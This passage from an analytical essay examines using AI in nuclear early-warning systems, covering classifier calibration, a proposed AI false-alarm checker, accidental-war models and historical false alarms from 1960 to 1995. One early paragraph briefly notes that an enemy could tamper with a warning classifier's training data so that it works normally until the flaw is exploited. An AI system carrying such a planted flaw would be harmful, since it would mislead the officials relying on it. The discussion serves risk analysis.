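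Paul Scharre, one of Horowitz's co-authors, made this the centre of the case against AI in *PONI Live Debate* (2025), held at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. He argued that AI systems perform terribly in situations outside their training data, and that a nuclear crisis would be one. Self-driving cars improved by driving on real roads, where they had accidents. A warning system cannot be trained in a real nuclear war, and nobody could tolerate the accidents. Scharre most feared that a system would work well in peacetime, gain its operators' trust and then fail in a crisis.

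Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who argued the other side, agreed that the training data are limited. She wanted machines to find patterns, classify objects and calculate flight paths, and people to decide what the results meant. Scharre did not object to automating simple, repeatable tasks with good data, such as landing an aircraft, but objected to automating information that feeds a nuclear decision and might look different in a crisis. Missile detection partly fits both categories, because a rocket's exhaust is much the same in peace and war, but a war may also bring jamming, damaged sensors and nuclear explosions.

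Scharre's claim that AI cannot adapt to new situations is too sweeping for current models, which solve many problems that were not in their training data. But his objection holds without that claim, because nobody can measure in advance how often a classifier would be right during a nuclear attack. The same is true of older software and of warning staff, who have never seen such an attack either, though errors in older software are usually easier to trace than errors in a neural network. Even so, Michael Depp and Scharre wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024) that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning if governments implemented it properly.

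An enemy can feed a warning system false signals or tamper with its training data. Scharre warned that a system trained on tampered data can work normally until someone exploits the flaw. An error rate measured in peacetime testing would not include errors that an enemy caused deliberately.

### What a confidence score means

A classifier usually attaches a score to its answer, such as "99 per cent missile attack". The score is well calibrated if 99 out of 100 events with that score are attacks. Weather forecasters can check their calibration against thousands of days of past weather, but nobody can check a classifier's scores for nuclear missile attacks this way, because no such attack has ever happened.

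Training can also distort the classifier's score. Suppose engineers train it on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events so that it sees enough of both. A score of 99 per cent then means that an attack is 99 times as likely as a harmless event, if the two were equally likely to begin with. On a day when the chance of an attack is one in a million, the same evidence makes an attack only about 0.01 per cent likely. In a crisis when the chance is one in 1,000, it makes an attack about 9 per cent likely. Engineers know how to correct for this, but they need an estimate of the chance of an attack, which nobody has.

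A design mistake can also produce a very high score. *Man and Machine* (2013) recounts a false alarm in 1960, when an American radar gave a warning at a level that supposedly meant a 99.9 per cent likelihood of attack. The radar had picked up echoes that its designers had not allowed for. The figure measured how well the signals matched the designers' idea of an attack and did not account for causes they had overlooked. A president who is given a percentage needs to know how likely an attack was assumed to be before the warning, and which past events support the figure.

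### A program that argues for restraint

*A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) proposes using AI to look for evidence that an alarm is false, whereas most proposals use it to detect attacks sooner or more accurately. Sankaran thinks the warning system is already so fast that AI may make it only slightly faster. In past crises, people prevented disaster by questioning an alarm or refusing to react to one, often on little more than instinct. An algorithm trained on earlier false alarms and equipment failures could test a new alarm quickly and give a frightened leader a reason to wait.

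This avoids part of the training problem, because there have been false alarms to train on but no nuclear attacks. However, very few of the false alarms were serious, and their causes have little in common. Barrett and colleagues list weather, a computer chip, wild animals and training tapes loaded at the wrong time. A program trained on all of these might not recognise a false alarm with a new cause.

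The value of the check also depends on what people do when it finds nothing wrong. Suppose the program correctly dismisses 90 per cent of false alarms and wrongly dismisses 5 per cent of true ones. If a crisis alarm starts with an even chance of being true, a dismissal reduces that chance to about 5 per cent, but a failure to dismiss raises it to about 90 per cent. A program intended to encourage restraint would then strengthen the case for launching. That would be justified if the program could dismiss 90 per cent of false alarms of that kind. If the cause was new to the program, its failure to find a fault would mean very little, but a leader could easily take it as confirmation that the alarm was true.

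The check therefore has to be independent of the warning it examines. A program that reads the fused model's output will repeat that model's errors, but one that examines raw sensor data, equipment logs and other intelligence may find them. An enemy might also try to make a real attack look like a known fault. For a state with submarines that would survive an attack, wrongly dismissing a real warning is less disastrous than launching in response to a false one, so the check is more promising for such a state than for one that could lose its whole force.

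### Models of accidental war

Several researchers have tried to estimate how often false alarms would lead to war. The early American models divide the emergency conference into three levels: a missile display conference to look at the first sign of a launch, a threat assessment conference if the danger seems serious, and a missile attack conference with the president.

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, modelled the sequence from alarm to launch using NORAD's data on false alarms. They concluded that a lengthy crisis, with both superpowers ready to launch on warning, would have about a 50 per cent chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. Barrett and colleagues explain that this estimate concerns serious alarms that staff have not resolved when time runs out, and that it differs from the chance of war because a leader could still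 decide to wait. Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how often such crises happen.

The central calculation compares two lengths of time. Barrett and colleagues adapted it for their own model, and they assume that staff resolve most alarms quickly and a few much more slowly, following what statisticians call an exponential distribution. That gives:

chance that an alarm outlasts the decision time = e^(−w/y)

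Here *w* is the decision time, *y* is the average time that staff need to resolve an alarm, and *e* is about 2.718. With 149 alarms a year, the middle value in the American data that Barrett and colleagues use, and a decision time of ten minutes, the chance of at least one unresolved alarm in a thirty-day crisis is about 8 per cent if staff need two minutes on average and about 64 per cent if they need four. Two more minutes of decision time would reduce these figures to 3 and 46 per cent. In this model, extra decision time makes an accident less likely, but a modest error in the guess about *y* has a larger effect.

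In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), a master's thesis, US Navy lieutenant Barbara Marsh criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every missile display conference as a false alarm, although NORAD also recorded test launches that it knew about in advance. The number of conferences had risen partly because the sensors had become more sensitive and the Soviet Union was testing more missiles. Sennott and Crissey also assumed that retaliation was automatic once an alarm had lasted too long, which left out the people who check it. In Marsh's own model, accidental war had a low probability under launch under attack and a significantly higher one under launch on warning. Barrett and colleagues later defined launch under attack as requiring evidence from both satellites and radars, and launch on warning as requiring evidence from only one of them.

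Their model, the most detailed of these, uses a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to work out how combinations of failures could cause an accident. The top of the tree is a launch by the United States or Russia in response to a mistaken warning, and the events that could lead to it are below, with separate branches for calm periods and crises. If several events must all happen, such as a false alarm reaching the president and the president ordering a launch, the model multiplies the rate of alarms by the chance of each further step. If any one of several events would be enough, it adds their rates. The possible starting points are ordinary false alarms, alarms that staff cannot resolve during a crisis, and a terrorist nuclear attack that resembles an attack by the other country.

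Barrett and colleagues gave each input a range and ran the model 10,000 times with different values. They took the number of alarms from American data for 1977 to 1983. They assumed zero to six crises per century, with two most likely, because the Cuban missile crisis was the only clear case in about fifty years. They also assumed that each crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days.

The average estimate was a 2 per cent chance of inadvertent war each year. The median was 0.9 per cent, and 90 per cent of the estimates lay between 0.02 and 7 per cent. The median falls to 0.3 per cent in a version that assumes leaders never believe a false alarm in calm periods. In the main version, about half of the risk comes from crises, although with these inputs they take up less than 0.2 per cent of the time. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, but much of the difference comes from Barrett and colleagues'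 assumption that the standard of evidence is lower during a crisis.

The chance that a leader would launch on a false alarm is the weakest input. No leader has ever done so, and Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case, in Russia in 1995, in which a leader had explicitly considered it. They start by treating every probability from zero to one as equally likely, then adjust for cases in which a leader considered launching but did not. With only one such case, the average launch probability is one in three, and almost all of that figure comes from the starting assumption.

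The years without a war do little to narrow the range of possible annual risks. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without an inadvertent war are enough to reject, with 95 per cent confidence, an annual risk above about 8 per cent. With a risk of 2 per cent a year, there would still be almost an even chance of avoiding such a war for 37 years.

Other estimates seem to agree, but they are not fully independent. The engineer Martin Hellman put the risk of nuclear war between the two countries from all causes at about 1 per cent a year, and Barrett and colleagues took their crisis frequency from him. Lundgren (*What Are the Odds*, 2018) used Bayes' rule to estimate that the chance of nuclear war over 66 years was more than 50 per cent, or about 1 per cent a year, but this includes wars that grow out of a crisis or conventional fighting without any false alarm.

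Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, defends such models partly because they can reveal paths to war people would otherwise miss, but accepts that methods from nuclear power and spaceflight are hard to transfer to deterrence. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) does not estimate the size of the present risk. Under the standard in the National Academies' 2024 report of the same title, a reliable analysis must in principle include every path to the outcome. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they have left out many paths and that some of their inputs are probably too high. They advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values.

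The trends are more useful for judging AI. The results depend heavily on decision time, the number of serious alarms and the chance that a leader launches. If both countries moved their missile submarines far enough from each other's coasts to lengthen the flight time, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. Fewer false alarms also reduce the risk, but by less than one might expect, because Barrett and colleagues estimate the chance that officials will pass an alarm up to the president from how many they have stopped before. A shorter record makes that estimate less certain.

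That comes from their statistical method, but something similar could happen in a warning centre. If a classifier halved the number of false alarms that reached a president, but its good record made the president twice as likely to believe each one, the risk from those alarms would not change.

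## False alarms in the United States, 1960 to 1980

American warning staff had to rule out a possible attack on North America about once every five days in 1979, and nearly twice as often in the first half of 1980. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater published the official counts in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), after two alarms in June 1980 had sent bomber crews running to their aircraft.

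| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences dealt with harmless things the sensors had picked up, or with changes to a sensor that might make it produce odd data. The most serious alarms of the period came from false data produced by NORAD's own computers and communications equipment. NORAD kept no record of such errors until June 1980, although its spokesmen thought they might happen two or three times a year.

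Real objects caused two of the four threat assessment conferences. On 3 October 1979 a radar in Oregon misidentified a rocket body falling from orbit as a submarine-launched missile. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles in an exercise, and the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*. In the other two cases, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980, nothing was flying. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), lists a fifth conference on 6 June 1980, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, places the alarm below the level of a threat assessment conference. Earlier, a computer error in a radar system had led to a conference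 on 21 June 1978, which Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, counted as the third that year.

### The moon, and a missile from Cuba

On 5 October 1960 a new warning radar at Thule in Greenland indicated that dozens of Soviet missiles were on their way, with a supposed 99.9 per cent likelihood of attack. NORAD went to its highest alert level, according to *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* in Gulf News. Officials later worked out that the radar had detected the moon rising over Norway. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to come back, by which time the radar has sent out more pulses, so the equipment registered the late echoes as much closer objects.

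Staff soon understood that the report was false. In an often-repeated story, NORAD's deputy commander asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York for a United Nations meeting. The United States had no infrared warning satellites yet, so Khrushchev's location provided some of the evidence that a second kind of sensor would provide later.

On 28 October 1962, while American nuclear forces were on high alert during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to land near Tampa, Florida. The operators had been running a simulated launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. NORAD had almost no time to check the report, and learned it was wrong when the predicted time of impact passed and nobody reported an explosion. Scott Sagan reconstructs the episode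 in *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

The false alarm came when people had the most reason to believe it, although a single missile would have been an unlikely way to begin a nuclear war. Like the 1979 alarm, it arose from test data.

### The exercise attack of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon command centre, at its backup in Maryland and at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which at the time ran the US bombers and land-based missiles. According to the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles.

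NORAD was testing its new 427M computer system on the same machines that handled live warnings, and a simulated attack had got into the live display. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents on these alarms, reports that the simulation was part of the software test and crossed into the warning display for reasons nobody could explain. This corrects newspaper reports that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and that a person, a computer or both might have caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but officials turned the request down for lack of funds.

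Some aircraft took off before anyone had established whether the attack was real. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war took off without the president aboard. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces went on alert. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear force had gone to a higher alert (*NORAD False Alarm*, Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that missile crews were on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, and Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, describes a full alert. Brown's account probably deserves more weight because he wrote it within two weeks and could question the commands involved, though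 he was also defending a system he was responsible for.

Officers at SAC and the Pentagon, which received some sensor data directly, discovered the error within a minute by comparing that data with NORAD's processed display. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had found none of the 200-odd submarine missiles on the display. NORAD's own staff began to notice inconsistencies at about the same time.

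Brown reports that less than six minutes passed between the first alarm and a firm conclusion that it was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's formal assessment that no attack was under way. The test data went out for three minutes. The two accounts may use different start or end points. Either way, the check would have taken roughly a fifth to a quarter of a thirty-minute missile flight.

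The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and complained about reports that nobody had told Carter about it. Odom (1979), in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, interpreted the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, who advised the secretary of state on Soviet policy, disagreed. In a State Department (1979) memorandum, he asked whether Americans would not worry about a similar Soviet alarm, and added that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them was disturbing. The following year, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American aircraft responding to a false alarm and raise their own alert. A defence official could only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

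### The random twos of June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and within seconds the count jumped to 200. Six minutes after the first false warning, the display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, then 220 more that had supposedly already landed. These figures come from *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense report that Brown sent to Carter that month.

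The fault lay in the communications equipment. To check that the lines were working, NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty chip in the device that prepared these messages replaced some of the zeros with twos, at random. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed a missile, and NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other command posts. The chip cost 46 cents. GAO also blamed the software, which did not adequately check outgoing warnings.

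SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's staff still sent the bomber and tanker crews to start their engines, because the duty officer had instructions to do so on any indication of an attack. The president's airborne command post taxied into position, and the Pentagon's watch officer held it there, according to a fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser. The Pacific Command's equivalent took off and stayed airborne for several hours, although NORAD had by then judged the alarm false.

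Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that staff concluded the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts had different numbers. Brown (1980) says in *False Missile Alerts* that the right people recognised the mistake within two or three minutes. Yet the threat assessment conference did not end until thirty-two minutes after the first false display, and SAC's alert ended a minute later. The Pentagon's duty officer had called the conference largely to make sure everyone knew that there was no attack. During the conference, the Atlantic Command wrongly reported signs of submarine missiles, according to a NORAD chronology by Budura (1980), *3/6 June False Indications*.

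Models of accidental war require an estimate of how long staff take to resolve an alarm, which for this one could be either three minutes or thirty-two. Officers doubted the data almost at once, but took half an hour to find out what staff at each centre were seeing, agree that the alarm was false and stand everybody down.

The chip had already produced a brief error on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the backup centre in Maryland showed 9,000. Nobody had time to react. After 3 June engineers installed a program to catch the error, and NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce it. As in November, the system being used for testing was also giving live warnings. The error came back on 6 June, when SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's six and the backup centre's 2,020. The new program failed to catch it, and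 bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD reported almost immediately that it had no confidence in the data, and SAC's alert ended after seventeen minutes.

The diagnosis that a cheap chip caused the false alarm is a little uncertain. A contractor who examined the equipment concluded that the chip was the cause, but in July Brown told Carter in writing that NORAD could not make the chip fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

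### The night call to Brzezinski

Robert Gates, who served on Carter's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA, told the best-known story about these alarms in a 1996 memoir. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, woke Brzezinski with a call at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have between three and seven minutes to decide, and wanted confirmation of the launch and its targets before calling the president. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

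The date of the call is in doubt. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates it to 9 November 1979, and Gates's explanation, that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer, fits that alarm. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which seems more likely. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, and the 200 and 2,020 missiles shown on SAC's displays add up to nearly Gates's figure. Odom also wrote that he had monitored the June conference call "last night" and found it eerie. In November, by contrast, officials told the press that the alert had not seemed urgent enough to notify top officials, according to NTI's summary of *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979).

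But Brzezinski's own memorandum to Carter after the June alarm, *Missile Warning Incident* (Brzezinski, 1980), does not mention a night call. Gates was writing many years after the event, repeating what Brzezinski had told him, and may have combined two alarms. The story is poor evidence of how close Carter came to receiving a false warning. If it is broadly right, the White House was still receiving incorrect numbers after officers in the command centres had begun to doubt them.

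### What the military repaired

The Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test centre so that engineers no longer had to test software on the live warning system. NORAD removed missile counts from the line-check message and added programs to check that each outgoing warning matched the incoming data. It also installed a screen showing what it was sending to the other command posts, with an alarm to alert its staff whenever a real warning went out. NORAD relied on its backup computer until engineers had verified the fixes.

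These repairs dealt with failures that had already happened, but two other changes could also help with an unfamiliar fault. The command centres kept a telephone line permanently open so that staff could compare displays at once, and SAC no longer sent crews to their aircraft at every indication of attack. Under most conditions, its duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. Budura describes the new rule as waiting either for NORAD to express confidence or for direct sensor data. The rule would delay the bombers slightly in a real attack, when they would have very little time to spare.

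Hart and Goldwater wanted to keep the people who judge whether an attack is happening separate from the people who respond to it. They also blamed the old equipment on slow purchasing rules. GAO found no link between those rules and the false alarms. It criticised divided management and an order that NORAD use standard military computers, which were inadequate for the job. It expected no complete replacement before 1988.

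Brown warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might one day cause another false alert, but was sure that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible. Sagan is less confident, and argues that officials blamed cheap chips and careless individuals to avoid examining the system's design. *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War* (Odom, 1980) gives some support to this argument. In it, Odom opposed a White House study partly because it could start debates about weaknesses in the command system, "debates we cannot win". He also pointed out that the Pentagon had already done a large study.

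### Doubt, and something to check it against

The clearest case of an officer using personal judgement is also the least famous. When the Oregon radar reported a submarine-launched missile on 3 October 1979, NORAD repeated that it had high confidence in the system. The procedure technically required the duty officer at the Pentagon to start a higher-level call with Brzezinski, Brown and the country's most senior general. The officer considered it but held back, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom, who was on the line at four in the morning, wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes (*SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, 1979). He told Brzezinski afterwards that the system could have connected the president instantly, but that the data were too uncertain for anyone to make a confident decision.

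That officer went against the procedure because confirmation was missing, not on a hunch. Staff in 1979 and 1980 also relied largely on evidence. The rules let a single source trigger precautions, such as starting engines, and staff took those precautions even when they suspected an error. They went no further because they could check other evidence, which showed no attack. These cases therefore provide little evidence about whether people will overrule a machine when they have no other evidence to check it against.

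The false alarms also show that some errors are harder to recognise than others. The random twos in June looked wrong because one screen showed 200 missiles while another showed none, which is implausible in a real attack. The exercise data in November were designed to resemble an attack and appeared at every command centre, and Brown conceded that NORAD's staff could not immediately recognise them as false. An error in a program that fuses sensor data would probably resemble the November error more than the June one.

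The sensors were unaffected in November, but test data entered the system at sensor sites twice the following March, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March the computer of a new radar that was still being tested classified a simulated missile as real and reported it to NORAD. On 6 March an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia followed a mistaken instruction, put a switch in the wrong position and sent out test data as genuine. Staff recognised both errors immediately. For the satellite test, they had three days' notice, warning lights and an open telephone line.

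In both cases the affected sensor's direct feed was itself false, so checking it would not have helped. Only another sensor, or knowledge of the test, could expose the mistake. The two errors came one day apart, one from a radar and one from a satellite station, the two types of source on which dual phenomenology relies. If a single exercise had put matching data into both, each would have confirmed the other's false warning. Staff would then have had to telephone the sites, rely on their view of Soviet intentions, or wait for an explosion, as in 1962.

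Sagan points out that the false alarms would have been more dangerous if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test, or if US-Soviet relations had been worse. The Soviet Union launched missiles in an exercise on 15 March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed. If the chip had failed during such an exercise, an officer who checked the satellites would have seen real missiles.

Repeated false alarms can also teach people to dismiss a true one. Brown told Carter that he was determined to prevent this. Hart and Goldwater thought the staff had handled the bad data well and that the country had come nowhere near war. But they noticed the confusion that followed, and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack if bad data had arrived just before it.

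## False alarms in the Soviet Union and Russia, 1983 and 1995

The Soviet Union designed its first warning satellites partly to avoid false alarms. American satellites look down on the Earth, where sunlit clouds can resemble a missile's exhaust. The Soviet system, Oko ("eye"), viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle across the edge of the Earth, so that a climbing missile would stand out against black space. Sunlight still caused a false alarm on 26 September 1983, when the system's computers reported five missile launches.

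### A system rushed into service

According to Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, Soviet engineers chose the shallow angle partly because they lacked sensors that could pick out a missile against the ground, and partly because a satellite hovering where it could look straight down on the United States would have been out of sight of every control station on Soviet territory. Oko satellites therefore followed long, narrow orbits that took them round the Earth twice a day. Each could watch the missile fields for about six hours a day, so continuous coverage needed at least four. The shallow angle also hid a missile for the first minute or so of its flight, a delay the designers accepted in return for fewer false alarms, as Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger*.

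The early satellites were unreliable. Of the thirteen launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each carried a charge that blew it up if it lost contact with the ground, and eleven of the first thirty-one were destroyed this way. By mid-1982 seven satellites were working at once, and the military put Oko on combat duty that year, although its software still had problems.

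The satellites sent their images to Serpukhov-15, a control station about 70 kilometres south-west of Moscow, where computers determined whether a bright spot was a launch. According to Podvig, the designers were particularly proud of having automated this judgement.

### The night of 26 September 1983

Relations with the United States were very bad that month. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet leaders feared a surprise American attack, and their intelligence services were looking for signs of one under a programme called RYAN.

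Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15. Shortly after midnight a siren went off, and the word "launch" appeared on a large red screen. A minute later the system reported a second missile, then three more, and the message changed to "missile strike". Petrov recalled thirty years later in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the system had given the alarm its highest reliability rating.

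*Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) reconstructs what the satellite probably detected. Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, and a straight line from it through Malmstrom Air Force Base, a major American missile field in Montana, would have led to the sun. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox high clouds over Montana could have acted as mirrors and sent a concentrated beam towards the satellite. The reflections came from above the thick lower air that would normally have absorbed them. As different clouds caught the light, the computers counted new launches. Forden and colleagues call this a guess, but the geometry fits, and Podvig also blames software that could not handle reflected sunlight.

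Petrov judged that the alarm was false less than five minutes after it began. He telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters to report a malfunction, and twenty-three minutes later nothing had exploded.

David Hoffman, a Washington Post reporter who interviewed Petrov, learned that an alert had already gone automatically to the General Staff, and officers there seem to have been calling Petrov for more information. Petrov therefore had to decide what to tell people who already knew about the alarm, although some popular versions of the story say he kept it from the high command.

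### Why Petrov doubted the alarm

Petrov gave several reasons in interviews over the years for reporting the alarm as false. Some came from his knowledge of the warning system and others from his idea of how a real attack would look.

| Reason for doubt | What it rested on | When it would not help |
|---|---|---|
| Oko had gone into service too early and had known faults | Knowledge of the machine | After years of reliable service |
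| The reliability rating was suspiciously high | Knowledge of the machine | If the officer did not know how the software produced the rating |
| Five missiles were too few to start a war | Expectations about an attack | In a large false alarm, like that of November 1979 |
| All the missiles came from one base | Expectations about an attack | If a fault affected several missile fields |
| The United States would not attack so suddenly | Expectations about an attack | In a war or an acute crisis |
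| Nobody had seen a missile by other means | Other evidence | Before other sensors could have detected one |

Few officers could have known Oko as well as Petrov did. He was deputy head of the department that worked on its algorithms and took regular shifts at the control station to keep up with the system, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). An alarm had to pass 28 or 29 checks to get the top rating, and Petrov doubted that a real launch could have passed them all under the conditions that night. The high rating therefore gave him a reason to doubt the alarm, although someone who had only learned to read the console would have had reason to believe it.

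Petrov was covering for a sick colleague, according to case studies of nuclear near misses by Chatham House, a London research institute. He thought that any colleague working that shift in his place would have confirmed the attack, because the others were professional soldiers trained to obey orders. This cannot be checked, though researchers have since put volunteers in a similar position.

Petrov's expectations about an attack were sensible but less reliable. They came from the Soviet belief that an American attack would be massive, so they would have misled him if the United States had planned a smaller one. They also would not have helped him recognize a false alarm if sunlight reflecting off more clouds had caused the system to report hundreds of launches.

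Petrov had little other evidence to go on. He told the BBC that operators watching the missile fields by another method had registered nothing, although the rules required staff to go by the computer. According to Chatham House, poor weather prevented a visual check. Soviet ground radars could give at most about fifteen minutes' warning, so the lack of a radar detection in the first five minutes was not evidence against an attack. Chatham House also says that Petrov checked other Oko satellites and found that their readings matched the alarm. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that the alarm came from a reflection that depended on one satellite's exact position, and no public record resolves the discrepancy.

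Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50. At those odds, his decision to call the alarm false depended as much on which mistake would be worse as on whether the system had failed.

### Whether Petrov prevented a war

The BBC article describes retaliation as almost certain if Petrov had reported the warning as genuine, and Petrov believed that nobody above him would have questioned it. Podvig's *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983* (2022), written for Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, the research project he runs, accepts Petrov's account and says he made the right decision, but argues that the Soviet Union would not have launched missiles in response to this alarm.

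According to Podvig, the Soviet Union had organised its forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate. In response to a warning, the General Staff and the political leadership could at most have issued a preliminary command, which prepared the forces to retaliate. No missile would have left its silo until the system detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was working towards a faster option that Russian specialists call launch under attack. They use the term differently from Americans, to mean firing the remaining missiles after the first warheads have landed, while others are still on their way.

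The command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff would also have assessed the alarm. Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised it as false. He does not say how, but waiting would probably have been enough. In a real attack, the radars would have begun to detect warheads about fifteen minutes after launch, and that night they would have found none.

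The main objection to this is Blair's view that launch on warning had become central to Soviet planning, in which case the General Staff might not have waited for the radars. Chatham House concludes that the alarm could very easily have ended in nuclear war, but that conclusion is hard to defend because it also accepts that the Soviet posture was probably to launch under attack. Even *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, which Podvig co-wrote, calls the incident "all but disastrous".

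Podvig's later argument is more convincing because it explains what a warning could and could not trigger. Soviet planners had good reason not to rely entirely on a satellite system that had been on duty for about a year. But the argument is based on knowledge of the procedures, since no records from that night are public, and Podvig concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm or said nothing. A preliminary command would have brought the Soviet Union one step closer to a launch while its leaders were already expecting an attack.

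Investigators questioned Petrov, who suspected them of looking for a scapegoat, and the army reprimanded him for mistakes in the logbook. Petrov thought the army could not have given him a medal without blaming the people who had built the system. The incident stayed secret until a retired general, Yuri Votintsev, mentioned it in his memoirs in the 1990s. A semi-official Russian history mentions a "stern conversation" between the defence minister and the system's chief designer, but dates the alarm to July.

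In 1984 the Soviet Union placed an Oko satellite in geosynchronous orbit, where it viewed the missile fields from a different angle. A reflection that dazzled one satellite was therefore unlikely to dazzle the other. Engineers also changed the software to filter out such reflections. The new satellite was the same type as the old ones, so it protected less well against a software error they might share than against this fault.

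### The rocket from Andøya

On 25 January 1995 Russian radars detected a real rocket and measured its flight correctly. American and Norwegian scientists had launched it shortly before sunrise from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. The Norwegian foreign ministry had written to neighbouring countries, including Russia, on 21 December. The letter gave the launch site, the areas where parts of the rocket would fall, and a launch period from 15 January to 10 February, but no exact time, because that depended on the weather.

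The radar crews never learned of the letter announcing the launch. Chatham House found one claim that the Russian foreign ministry had failed to pass it to the military, and another that it was lost in the post. The agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other of missile launches did not cover a scientific rocket from Norway.

Scientists often launched rockets from Andøya, but this one, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was larger than usual. Forden and colleagues compared its flight with that of a Trident, the missile that American submarines carry. The first two stages fell away too low for the radar to detect. The third also burned out below the radar's horizon, but its momentum carried it into view behind the rocket, at about the distance and speed of a Trident's discarded first stage. The fourth stage then climbed like a Trident's second stage. Finally, the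 rocket threw off its nosecone at about the same height and speed as a Trident does. The radars could not make out the object's shape, and Forden and colleagues consider it nearly certain that the radars' computers were programmed to raise an alarm when they detected this pattern.

Although the rocket was flying away from Russia, it crossed the path that missiles from the main American fields would take to Moscow. Russian planners had considered that a single missile might explode there, high above the atmosphere, to blind the radars before a larger attack. In 1995, therefore, even one missile could look like the start of an attack, whereas Petrov in 1983 had taken a small number of missiles as a sign of error. Blair said in an interview for PBS Frontline's *Russian roulette* that the Russian military took any unidentified launch from the Norwegian or Barents Sea seriously because Trident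 submarines sometimes patrolled there. A Trident missile fired from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after the radars first detected it.

The most reassuring evidence came from Oko, which had nearly its full number of satellites in January 1995 and showed no launches from the American missile fields. An attempt to blind the radars would have made little sense without missiles to follow. However, Oko could not rule out more Tridents, because it was not designed to detect launches at sea. That may explain why Russian leaders reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near the top of its flight, before ending the alert.

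### Yeltsin's briefcase

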